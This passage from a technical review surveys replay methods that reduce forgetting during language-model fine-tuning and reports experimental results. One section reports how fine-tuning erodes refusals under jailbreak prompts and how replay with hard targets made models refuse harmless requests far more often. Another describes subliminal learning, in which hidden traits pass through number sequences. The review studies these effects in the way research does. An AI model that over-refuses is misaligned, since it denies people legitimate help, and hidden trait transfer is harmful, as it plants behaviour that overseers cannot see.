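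Shi and colleagues also looked at questions that the original model had answered correctly, pooling the results of all their fine-tuning methods. On MATH-500, the fine-tuned models failed 17% of these questions when their answers were within about 25% of the original length, 84% when they were less than a quarter as long, and 37% when they were much longer. A change in length is therefore better seen as a sign that the model has changed than as the cause of every error. On BIG-Bench Hard, models with ordinary fine-tuning failed 27% of these questions even when their answers were roughly the original length, compared with 11% for models trained with InstructReplay.

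The MMLU score didn't reflect this damage because of how the program calculated it. The program shows the model a multiple-choice question, compares the probabilities of the four options as the next part of the text, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. Suppose options A to D have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes the model much more likely to begin with some other word, they might fall to 0.07, 0.015, 0.010 and 0.005. The model would then rarely choose a letter when writing its own answer, but the score would be unchanged because A is still the most probable option.

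An unchanged MMLU score is still evidence that the model kept the knowledge behind its answers, but it doesn't show that the model can work through a problem, follow a format or write a useful reply. Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama-2-7b-chat. Fine-tuning had little effect on its scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, but training on school mathematics reduced its win rate on AlpacaEval from 66.0% to 23.4%. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare the model's written answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

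### The recipe

InstructReplay starts with 9,600 prompts from UltraData-SFT, an existing collection of instruction data. The prompts are split equally among five categories: instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Shi and colleagues discard the collection's answers and have the original model answer each prompt once in its own chat template, at temperature 1 and without top-p sampling. They don't remove incorrect answers. They limit each answer to 512 tokens, which cuts off 34% to 41% of the answers, depending on the model.

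The prompts therefore come from outside the model, which generates only the answers. The average replay gradient still starts at zero, because the loss is computed only on the answers. The prompts don't need to cover all of pretraining, because InstructReplay is meant only to preserve the model's behaviour as an assistant.

During fine-tuning, every update uses 32 domain examples and 32 replayed answers. The loss is

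$$L = L_{\text{domain}} + 0.25\;\mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $r$ is a prompt and $z$ the reference model's answer to it. Training takes 300 updates, or one pass over both sets.

The loss averages over the tokens in each answer and then over answers, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. The original models' answers to the general prompts averaged about 340 tokens. With the factor of 0.25, a token in a 30-token domain answer therefore has about 45 times the weight of a token in a 340-token replayed answer. Replay succeeds despite this low weight per token, perhaps because little opposes it in the contexts it covers.

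Shi and colleagues chose a weight of 0.25 after trying 0, 0.25, 1 and 4 with SmolLM3 and Qwen3 on the engineering facts. Raising the weight to 4 reduced Qwen3's average drop only from 1.4 points to 1.2 and reduced its gain in new facts by a quarter. In SmolLM3, the higher weights didn't reduce forgetting at all. The engineering results for these two models are slightly favourable to InstructReplay because the weight was tuned on them. The biomedical runs and both Phi-4-mini runs are a fairer test because they used the same settings without further tuning.

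### What the models kept and what they learned

Shi and colleagues measured learning with 512 reworded questions about the taught facts. Three judge models checked each answer, which counted as correct if at least two of them found all the core facts in it. To measure forgetting, the researchers averaged the drops on the five general tests, counting any improvement as zero so that gains on one test could not offset losses on another.

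The average drop was 28.1 points without replay and 2.4 with InstructReplay, and none of the six runs with replay dropped more than 4.7 points. The share of correct answers about the new facts rose by 15.5 points with replay and 15.2 without it. Replay reduced this gain most for SmolLM3 on the engineering facts, from 7.6 points to 5.7.

Neither approach taught the models most of the facts. With InstructReplay, the models answered 37% to 39% of the biomedical questions correctly, up from 11% to 19%. On the engineering questions they reached only 15% to 17%, partly because the scoring rules excluded 138 of the 512 questions and counted them as failures. The experiments show that replay doesn't hinder a modest amount of factual learning, but they don't test whether it would hinder a model that had to memorise nearly everything.

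Some losses remained with InstructReplay. SmolLM3 dropped 10.9 points on HumanEval+ after training on either subject, though that is only seven of the 64 problems used. MMLU scores fell by an average of 1.3 points, slightly more than without replay. The largest MMLU drop was 4.6 points, for SmolLM3 after it learned the engineering facts, and repeating the training gave drops of 4.6 and 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues do not determine what caused these small losses.

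### The prompts determine what replay protects

Shi and colleagues varied the replayed text to find out which contexts the penalty should cover. They held fixed the replay weight, the number of updates and the ratio of replay to domain examples.

| Text in the penalty | Targets | Change in IFEval | Average drop | Gain in new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Answers in the domain data | Soft | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
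| Own BOS samples | Soft | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Collection's answers to general prompts | Hard | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Own answers to general prompts | Hard | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Own answers to general prompts | Soft | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Applying the KL penalty to the domain answers barely helped IFEval. The penalty was competing there with the loss that teaches the new facts. Suppose the next token in a domain answer is $g$. If the model could set its distribution at that position freely, the two terms together would be lowest at

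$$p(v) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[v=g] + \lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{1+\lambda},$$

where the first term in the numerator is 1 for $g$ and 0 for every other token. With $\lambda = 0.25$, this gives 80% of the probability to $g$ and divides the other 20% as the reference model would. Say that a domain answer ends at a point where the original model would have stopped with a probability of only 0.01. The best compromise is to stop with a probability of about 0.80. The model therefore learns to give short answers despite the penalty, and nothing in the loss discourages it from doing the same when someone asks for a letter.

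The domain answers in this comparison also contain only about a tenth as many tokens as the replayed answers. The BOS comparison controls for length, because Shi and colleagues trimmed each BOS sample to the length of the corresponding answer.

With equal amounts of text, BOS samples prevented about two thirds of the drop in IFEval scores, while the models' own answers to instructions prevented almost all of it. The gap was wider in code, where the drop was 15.9 points with BOS samples and 1.0 with instruction answers. It was also wider in Phi-4-mini than in SmolLM3. SmolLM3's average drops for engineering and biomedicine were 7.5 and 5.3 points with BOS samples, and 4.7 and 4.3 with instruction answers. Phi-4-mini's were 11.1 and 14.0 with BOS samples, and 2.7 and 1.4 with instruction answers.

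These figures probably underestimate what BOS replay can do. Shi and colleagues used a replay weight of 0.25, which had worked best with instruction answers, whereas Marek and colleagues tried weights of 1, 3 and 10 on a chat model. The original method also generates new replay text in stages from the frozen model, averages the loss over tokens instead of answers, and trains for five passes with four domain sequences for every replayed one. Shi and colleagues generated the text in advance and made a single pass with equal numbers of domain and replayed sequences. Their comparison isolates the effect of the text under one set of conditions, but a developer choosing between the methods would want to tune each one.

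The instruction prompts also had the advantage of covering instruction following, academic questions, mathematics and code, which are much the same abilities that the five tests measure. A check found no wording shared with the test questions, but similar subjects could still help. The advantage over BOS samples might come from the chat format, the match between prompts and tests, or both. Questions that the model writes itself, as in SA-SFT, would help separate these explanations because they use the chat format without anyone choosing the subjects. Shi and colleagues did not include such a run.

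The SA-SFT results are some evidence that the chat format matters more. Removing mathematics, logic and code from the dialogues didn't measurably lower GSM8K scores. But those experiments used different models and different new data, and GSM8K is much easier than MATH-500. For now, a developer who needs to preserve a particular ability has good reason to include prompts that call for it.

### The model's answers and the collection's answers

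UltraData-SFT includes an answer to each prompt, so the same prompts can be replayed with either those answers or the model's own. Both versions used hard targets. Forgetting averaged 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 points with UltraData-SFT's, while the gain in new facts was about the same.

This is what the theory of external text predicts. Yet the collection's answers did far better than no replay, and slightly better than the model's own BOS samples with soft targets. Full answers from another source evidently counteract the model's tendency to give short ones, even though they also introduce other changes.

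SmolLM3 accounts for a large part of the difference. Replaying the collection's answers lowered its MMLU score by 18.2 points in the engineering run and 12.3 in the biomedical run. One possible cause was formatting. About half of the academic answers began with an empty reasoning block, and SmolLM3 learned to reproduce the start of this block on MMLU questions with a probability of about 0.3. Shi and colleagues removed the blocks and retrained the model. It stopped producing them, but its MMLU score did not recover, and the average drop across the five tests rose to about 15 points in both subjects. They could not say whether other formatting, the length or quality of the answers, or a change in the model's knowledge was responsible.

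Without SmolLM3, the average drop was 2.4 points with the models' own answers and 5.8 with the collection's, so SmolLM3 alone doesn't explain the advantage of using a model's own answers. That advantage was large for Phi-4-mini, but for Qwen3 on the biomedical facts, the collection's answers did slightly better (a drop of 1.8 points compared with 2.1). Replaying a collection's answers may do little harm if they are close to the model's usual style.

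Matching the original solution length wasn't enough to preserve mathematics performance. The models trained on the collection's answers wrote MATH-500 solutions of the same median length as before but lost 4.3 points on the test. With InstructReplay, the solutions were slightly shorter than the originals, and the models lost 0.2 points.

The choice between hard and soft targets made little difference when the model had written the answers. The average drop was 3.1 points with hard targets and 2.4 with soft ones, and the confidence interval for their overall difference included zero in all six runs. The gap was larger in the Verilog experiment with Llama. Each update here contained roughly 10,000 to 12,000 replayed tokens, which may have been enough to average out most of the noise from single tokens.

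### Replaying old behaviour or rewriting the new answers

The main alternatives leave out general prompts and bring the new training data closer to the model's own style. Shi and colleagues compared InstructReplay with three of them:

- Self-Rewrite is their name for the method of Yang and colleagues, in which the original model rewrites the domain answers before training.
- SDFT here means the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, in which the model learns from its own attempts at the domain questions.
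- RAFT combines the original model's rewrites with the supplied answers, and also trains the model on its own attempts with feedback from the original model.

| Method | Gain in new facts | Average drop | GPU-hours per biomedical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 | Not recorded |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 | 0.9–1.4 |
| Self-Rewrite | 12.7 | 11.5 | 0.7–1.0 |
| SDFT | 8.5 | 14.2 | 3.6–9.1 |
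| RAFT | 16.2 | 14.0 | 4.8–7.9 |
| InstructReplay | 15.5 | 2.4 | 1.6–2.2 |

All three methods reduced forgetting by roughly half or more, but none came close to InstructReplay on average. Rewriting changed the style of the answers, but they were still replies to factual questions and so were fairly short, averaging between 40 and 142 tokens with Self-Rewrite and between 26 and 57 with RAFT. The training data therefore contained no letters, programs or long mathematical solutions.

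Rewriting worked best in Qwen3 on the engineering facts. Over three training runs, Self-Rewrite gained 9.8 points in new facts with an average drop of 4.5, while InstructReplay gained 9.3 with a drop of 3.5, a difference too small to favour either method. In SmolLM3 on the biomedical facts, the average drop over three runs was much larger with Self-Rewrite (24.6 points) and RAFT (26.0) than with InstructReplay (4.2).

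Rewriting can also introduce errors into the facts the developer wants to teach. In one case, SmolLM3 expanded the abbreviation INGP as "Neural Image Generation Pipeline", which the source did not support. In another, RAFT added a range of "30% to 50%" to a finding about strokes that had no such figure. In a check of 192 rewritten answers containing numbers, Self-Rewrite kept all the original numbers in 178, and RAFT did so in 189.

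The GPU-hours in the table cover only training. InstructReplay took about twice as long to train as Self-Rewrite, but less than half as long as RAFT or SDFT. It also requires generating answers before training. Generating the BOS samples took between 1.6 and 2.0 GPU-hours per model, and the instruction answers probably took a similar amount, which would be close to that of a training run. A developer generates the answers once per model and can reuse them for other subjects. Self-Rewrite and RAFT also need preparation before training, which must be repeated for each new dataset.

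Shi and colleagues did not test replay and rewriting together. They used only small models and switched off the optional reasoning mode for both training data and tests, so the results may not apply to models that write long chains of reasoning before answering.

### Do refusals survive?

Fine-tuning can also damage a chat model's learned refusals, and few experiments have tested whether self-generated replay preserves them. The prompts in InstructReplay had no category for harmful requests, and Shi and colleagues list safety behaviour among the abilities they did not test. The SA-SFT and BOS experiments described above also measured general abilities and not refusals. The available evidence comes from related methods.

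Having the model rewrite the new data somewhat reduces the loss of safety behaviour. Yang and colleagues measured how often Llama-2-7b-chat responded safely to harmful requests that included a jailbreak, text designed to defeat the model's safety training. The rate fell from 88.9% to 54.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, and to 65.6% when the model had first rewritten the answers. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it fell to 52.7% without rewriting and 86.2% with it. They detected refusals by searching for keywords, a rough method. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on a model's own attempts at a new task could also help preserve safety behaviour.

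Developers have already used self-written answers in safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote refusals to harmful requests and answers to harmless Alpaca instructions. The harmless answers served as a "utility anchor" that kept the model's ordinary replies stable while further training strengthened its refusals. This resembles InstructReplay, which also pairs external prompts with the original model's answers, but the new training was itself about safety. Zheng and colleagues restored a damaged model's safety with ten self-written refusals, but they did this after fine-tuning instead of replaying the refusals during it.

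Experiments with stored refusals from a dataset give more direct evidence about replay. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. When they replayed 250 of the safety examples and trained the model to match its earlier logits on them, it complied with 0.5%. Its mathematics score was 22.0 with replay and 24.8 without.

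A penalty that used only the mathematics data was also effective. It kept the model's internal representations of that data close to their earlier values, which reduced compliance with harmful requests to 2.7%. But when 20% of the new training examples were harmful, compliance rose to 55.6% with this penalty and only 3.5% with replay. So a penalty on the new data can sometimes protect behaviour that the data doesn't contain, but here it was much less robust than replay.

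Replaying refusals can make a model too cautious. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated the effects of hard and soft targets. They trained chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, and replayed the same 500 examples during each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. All the answers came from the dataset, and the soft targets were the original model's logits on them.

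The table shows results averaged over three task orders. Harmless requests here are ones that look dangerous but aren't.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered (%) | Mistral: harmless requests refused (%) | Llama: harmful requests answered (%) | Llama: harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks without replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
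| Replay with hard targets | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Replay with soft targets | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Replay with both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Soft targets kept both models near their starting behaviour, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused about three quarters of the harmless ones. Using the dataset's answers as hard targets made Mistral much safer but much less useful. Scores on the three new tasks were similar with every method, so a developer who checked only those would have missed this change. On two task orders, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in Mistral's replay data reduced its unnecessary refusals by 11 to 15 points, while its compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points.

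Faithful self-generated replay should act like the soft targets here, because training on the original model's samples has the same average effect as training on its full distributions. If so, it would preserve the refusals of a model that already behaves well but would not make Mistral safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado came close to testing this when they recorded the original model's replies to the 500 prompts to select suitable examples, but they trained on the dataset's answers instead.

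If a model starts out unsafe, its developer can filter its answers before training on them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) does this for reasoning models that comply with harmful requests. It adds an instruction telling the model that the request is harmful, which produces more refusals, and keeps only the responses that a safety classifier accepts. The model still wrote these responses, but they don't represent how it normally responds. Training on them is therefore a way to improve the model's behaviour, and it needs the same checks for unnecessary refusals as any other safety training.

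## Text written by other models: tests of what makes a corpus compatible

With hard targets, a model usually forgets less when the replay text is its own. This text may help because it is familiar to the model, because its quality is high, or because a model learns more readily from a copy of itself than from a different model. Quality is the weakest explanation. In the SA-SFT experiments, dialogues from Qwen 2.5 7B left Llama 3 8B worse at school mathematics, even though Qwen is the better model at it. Familiarity explains more, but it is usually measured by the text's average likelihood, which does not reliably predict which corpora help.

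### Familiarity as low perplexity

Researchers often measure familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A model that always spread its probability evenly over $k$ tokens would have a perplexity of $k$. For a single token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. One surprising token can dominate the perplexity of a short text. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each have a perplexity of 1.1, and adding a third with a probability of 0.01 raises it to 5.0.

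*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning causes less forgetting when the model already finds the training answers predictable. The researchers studied answers to the new task, not replay text. They had Llama 3 8B attempt each training problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, up to 32 times at a temperature of 0.7, and kept only the correct answers. In another run, the model used Yang and colleagues' method to rewrite the reference answers. They trained with LoRA on 374 problems and tested the model on mathematics (MATH and GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and database queries (BIRD).

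| Training answers | Perplexity | MBPP (new task) | MATH | GSM8K | ARC | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 59.3 | 31.4 | 72.6 | 78.2 | 20.5 |
| Reference answers | 4.83 | 57.9 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 59.1 | 17.6 |
| Rewritten by the model | 1.69 | 54.1 | 30.0 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 19.2 |
| Model's own correct answers | 1.16 | 61.6 | 33.4 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 20.0 |
| Reference answers, surprising tokens masked | – | 61.1 | 32.0 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 20.7 |

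Training on the reference answers cut the model's GSM8K score by three quarters, while training on its own answers didn't lower the score. Both sets of answers were correct, so correctness can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama on MBPP answers from other models, including GPT-4o and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and higher perplexity was again associated with more forgetting.

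Training a model on its own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting this well. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama forgot a great deal after training on its own correct answers to two of three new tasks.

### Masking the surprising tokens

A model's own answers differ from reference answers in length, method and layout as well as perplexity. To isolate the effect of perplexity, Wu and colleagues kept the reference answers but masked the loss on every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). The model still read these tokens, which made up 20% to 24% of the total, but was not trained to predict them.

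Llama's forgetting disappeared, as the last row of the table shows, although the model had written none of the text. This is good evidence that a corpus need not come from the model itself to prevent forgetting. Masking also took less than five minutes of computation, compared with almost 17 hours to generate and filter the model's own answers.

A control experiment on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma weakens the case that low perplexity is what prevents forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's scores on the other tasks by an average of 38.2% of their original values. Masking the most surprising quarter of the tokens eliminated this drop. But masking a random quarter reduced it to 8.6%, and masking the least surprising quarter reduced it to 7.9%, even though this raised the average perplexity of the remaining tokens. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which tokens were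 masked.

The baseline was probably unstable. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers made both models worse at MBPP, the task they were trained on. When Wu and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, the average performance drop on other tasks shrank from 34.7% to 1.6% for Llama and from 38.2% to 4.7% for Gemma. Masking still did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning at the lower rate.

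Masking can also prevent forgetting by preventing learning. Gemma's MBPP score stayed at 51.06 after masked training. Llama's rose by 3.1% of its original value, but that gain is hard to distinguish from noise, because the score also rose by 2.2% in another run where a KL penalty kept the measured weight change at zero.

Runs that changed Llama's weights by similar amounts give better evidence that perplexity matters. With strong weight decay and dropout, two common ways to restrain training, fine-tuning on all the tokens moved the weights about as far as masked training did. It still lowered performance on the other tasks by 3.5% to 11.2%, while masked training raised it by 1.9%. Surprising tokens thus seem to push the weights in more harmful directions, which agrees with the Fisher measurements in *MixSD*.

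### When a model's own words are unfamiliar

*MixSD* also separates familiarity from authorship. The model writes training answers about invented facts, one token at a time. For each token, its prompt includes the correct answer with probability $1-\lambda$ and omits it with probability $\lambda$. The model writes every token regardless of $\lambda$, but a higher $\lambda$ keeps the text closer to what it would normally write.

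| Training answers | Qwen3 1.7B: facts learned | Qwen3 1.7B: general tests | Qwen3 8B: facts learned | Qwen3 8B: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 72.2 |
| Supplied answers | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 46.1 |
| Own words, $\lambda=0$ | 96 | 8.6 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Own words, $\lambda=0.3$ | 100 | 39.9 | 99 | 70.0 |
| Own words, $\lambda=0.5$ | 97 | 40.3 | 97 | 72.4 |
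| Own words, $\lambda=0.7$ | 71 | 36.1 | 73 | 70.8 |

The general tests cover mathematics, code and knowledge. In the smaller model, training on answers written entirely with the correct answer in view caused even more forgetting than training on the supplied answers. With the right prompt, a model can write text that would be very unlikely without that prompt. Which model wrote the text matters less here than whether the text is likely in the context where training uses it.

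The added tokens may also act as weak replay, because each token drawn without the correct answer in the prompt is a fair sample from the reference model. Adding too many interferes with learning. At $\lambda=0.7$, both models missed more than a quarter of the facts.

### Unprompted text with no new task

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a corpus's likelihood under a model doesn't predict whether it suits that model, so familiarity isn't all that matters. They fine-tuned small base models only on BOS samples. Their experiments therefore measure how the text itself affects a model, not how well it prevents forgetting when the model is trained on downstream data.

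Each corpus contained about 5 million tokens, and training made 40 passes over it at a very low learning rate. The comparison corpus was the same amount of text from Common Corpus, a public multilingual collection.

Training Qwen2.5-0.5B on its own samples raised its scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and those scores stayed higher. Its GSM8K score rose early and then fell back towards its starting level. Training on Common Corpus produced no gain on GSM8K and steadily lowered the model's score on code.

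Training on faithful samples of a model's own output should not change the model on average, so these gains need an explanation. Two features of the training changed the model mildly. The best results often came from samples drawn at a temperature of 1.25, which flattens the distribution. In the three-token example, this lowers the target for the most likely token from 0.70 to about 0.63. Forty passes over a small corpus also teach the model the corpus's accidental patterns.

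Alemohammad and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on text from four sources, all sampled at a temperature of 1.25. The model's own text worked best, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model trained by a different recipe, was less useful. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B was the least useful and often lowered the scores. The differences were clearest in mathematics and code.

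This ranking is strong evidence against the view that better models simply write better training text. LLaMA-3.2-1B learned no more from Qwen's text than from its own samples, and did worse on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge with Qwen's text, so Qwen's text wasn't better in general. Qwen samples that were less similar to GSM8K problems raised the GSM8K score as much as the more similar ones, so resemblance to the test questions didn't explain the gains.

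The researchers conclude that a corpus must be compatible with the model that learns from it. They suggest that compatible text strengthens abilities that the model acquired in pretraining but doesn't fully use. However, they infer compatibility from the results and don't measure the direction of the weight updates, so developers cannot yet use the idea to predict which corpus will work. The researchers also didn't control what the source models wrote about, so the ranking may partly reflect differences in subject matter or language.

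Results on LLaMA-3.2-1B limit the conclusion further. The model's own samples improved its scores only on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and comprehension, and Common Corpus often did as well or better. No corpus improved its mathematics, and both its own samples and Common Corpus made its code worse. In Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment, by contrast, public text with hard targets made the chat version of this model forget more than no replay did. Public text may do no harm when the learning rate is low and the model has nothing else to learn, but may do harm when it adds a second training signal to demanding fine-tuning.

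### Equal likelihood, opposite effects

Alemohammad and colleagues measured the average loss of Qwen2.5-0.5B on its own samples and on LLaMA's. At lower temperatures, Qwen's loss was lower on its own samples. At a temperature of 1.25, the losses were almost equal, at 9.10 on Qwen's text and 9.01 on LLaMA's. Yet training on Qwen's text improved the model's reasoning, while training on LLaMA's left it unchanged or worse. When they repeated the test on LLaMA, its loss was 8.88 on its own text and 8.93 on Qwen's, and the two corpora again had different effects.

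These losses are extremely high. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 9.1 means a perplexity of about 9,000, compared with 4.83 for the reference answers to MBPP. Guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a loss of only 11.9. Much of this text must be close to nonsense, as is common when sampling long passages at a high temperature.

An average over such text can hide large differences between tokens. A corpus in which half the tokens have a loss of 2 and half a loss of 16 has the same average as one in which every token has a loss of 9, but only the first contains anything predictable. Training on two corpora with the same average loss can also move the weights in different directions. The result therefore rules out average likelihood as a general predictor, but it doesn't overturn the findings on ordinary training answers, whose perplexities were between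 about 1 and 5.

### Losing exact recall

A model's own text can also cause a loss that standard tests don't detect. Language models memorise some passages from pretraining word for word. Alemohammad and colleagues tested this on two models from the Pythia family, whose pretraining data is public. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 40,000 passages from Wikipedia, Enron emails, web pages and GitHub code, and counted how often its most likely continuation matched the original exactly.

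They then trained each model for 40 passes on unprompted samples it had generated, again at a temperature of 1.25. The results at the higher of two learning rates were:

| Model | Text passages recalled: before | After | Code passages recalled: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | about 184 | near zero (97% fewer) | about 1,900 | about 950 |
| Pythia-6.9B | about 540 | about 34 (94% fewer) | about 2,660 | about 1,390 |

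The paper's summary gives the drop in recall as over 95%, which is accurate only for text passages in the smaller model. Although recall fell, the larger model gained about 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.5 on HellaSwag. The smaller model's benchmark scores rose at first and later declined. At the lower learning rate, the larger model's recall and benchmark scores barely changed.

Exact recall is fragile because every token has to be right. If training left each token of a 50-token passage with a 95% chance of remaining the model's first choice, independently of the others, the model would reproduce the whole passage only 8% of the time. A multiple-choice answer stays the same as long as the model still scores the same option highest.

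The samples do little to protect these passages. A corpus of 5 million tokens is tiny compared with the roughly 300 billion Pythia was trained on, so it will contain very few of them, and a high temperature makes exact quotations even rarer. The model also assigned lower probability to the original passages after training, so the forgetting was not just an effect of the decoding method.

Alemohammad and colleagues present the erasure of memorised passages as a benefit, since a model that recites its training data can reveal private information. A developer whose model must quote laws or software licences exactly would see it as damage. They report no comparison with other training text on Pythia, so it is unclear whether a model's own samples erase memorised passages faster than public text would. None of the replay experiments described above measured exact recall, so their good scores don't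 show that it survived.

### Own and outside answers in Cortex

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference between using a model's own text and using another model's. The method stores information from a prompt in the model's weights. A frozen copy of the model reads new facts and writes questions and answers about them. A trainable copy then reads the same questions and answers without the facts, and learns to match the frozen copy's next-token distributions. Four general questions, each with the model's answer, help limit forgetting.

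The researchers used this method to teach 50 changed facts to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then repeated the training with answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had received the same facts and questions.

| Measure (%) | Original model | Own answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the changed facts | – | 89.5 | 21.4 |
| MMLU | 86.6 | 75.8 | 15.9 |

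The questions, the loss, the number of passes and the size of the trainable update were the same in both cases. The soft targets in both were the frozen GPT-OSS model's own probabilities at each position of the answer. Training used no hard targets. The paper does not specify whether the answers to the four general questions also changed.

An MMLU score of 15.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing. Here the model had to write its answer, and an unreadable answer counted as wrong, so the training must have damaged its ability to give answers in a usable form. The score therefore can't measure how much knowledge the model lost.

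Soft targets made the source of the text almost irrelevant in Marek and colleagues' experiments, so their failure here needs explaining. In ordinary replay, both models read the same context, but in Cortex the frozen model also reads the new information $C$. For a question $q$ and answer $y$, training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid C,q,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big),$$

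which is not zero at the start, because the loss is meant to teach the facts in $C$. These soft targets change the model's behaviour instead of preserving it, and the answer text determines where the change happens.

This suggests why the model learned so little from Gemini's answers. Training on its own wording changes predictions it will make when it answers by itself, while Gemini's wording changes predictions that follow phrases it would rarely write. The collapse on MMLU is harder to explain, and Zhang and colleagues do not investigate it. It may have happened because GPT-OSS, which normally reasons before answering, lost the format of its responses.

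The training setup could cause forgetting even with the model's own text. When Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of low-rank update to train GPT-OSS-20B on its own successful attempts at ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, its MMLU score fell to 36.1% and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 71.4% to zero. An update that instead added new units to the network kept MMLU at 82.7%.

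They compared the model's own answers with outside answers in eight settings, across two models, but discuss only this one in detail, so the size of its effect is probably not typical. The result is good evidence that the source of the answers can matter when soft targets teach something new. In replay, both models read the same context, so the result is not evidence against using public text with soft targets there.

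### Subliminal learning and the same-model effect

Training on text can also affect a copy of the model that wrote it in ways unrelated to the text's apparent meaning. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal.

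Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that began pretraining from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

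The same reasoning applies to replay, with the reference model as the teacher. Once fine-tuning has moved the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the average replay step is about $-\eta F\Delta\theta$, with $\eta$ the learning rate and $F$ the Fisher information. Its inner product with $-\Delta\theta$, the direction back to the reference model, is

$$(-\eta F\Delta\theta)\cdot(-\Delta\theta) = \eta\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta \ge 0.$$

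On average, then, replay never moves the weights away from the reference model in this approximation, even if the text is about an unrelated subject. This could be why dialogues without mathematics protected the model's ability in school mathematics in the SA-SFT experiments.

Tang and colleagues tested how closely teacher and student must be related. They gave small Pythia and OLMo teachers a preference for an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained student models on those numbers with hard targets. Control students learned from numbers written by teachers without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

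| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different corpus | 37 | 2.1 |
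| OLMo: different starting weights, same corpus | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, contrary to what the earlier results suggested. But it was far stronger when teacher and student were the same model, which supports a same-model effect with hard targets. In OLMo, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing.

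Qwen2.5-0.5B learned more from Qwen2.5-7B than from Qwen3-8B. Starting weights can't explain this result either, because models of different sizes cannot begin from the same weights. Similar pretraining data is a more likely reason.

With soft targets, the same-model advantage was inconsistent. The student wrote continuations of public text, and the teacher supplied the probabilities. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher built from a different model passed on more of the preference than one built from the student's own base model. This resembles the replay results, in which the source of the text mattered much more with hard targets, although here the student, not the teacher, wrote the text.

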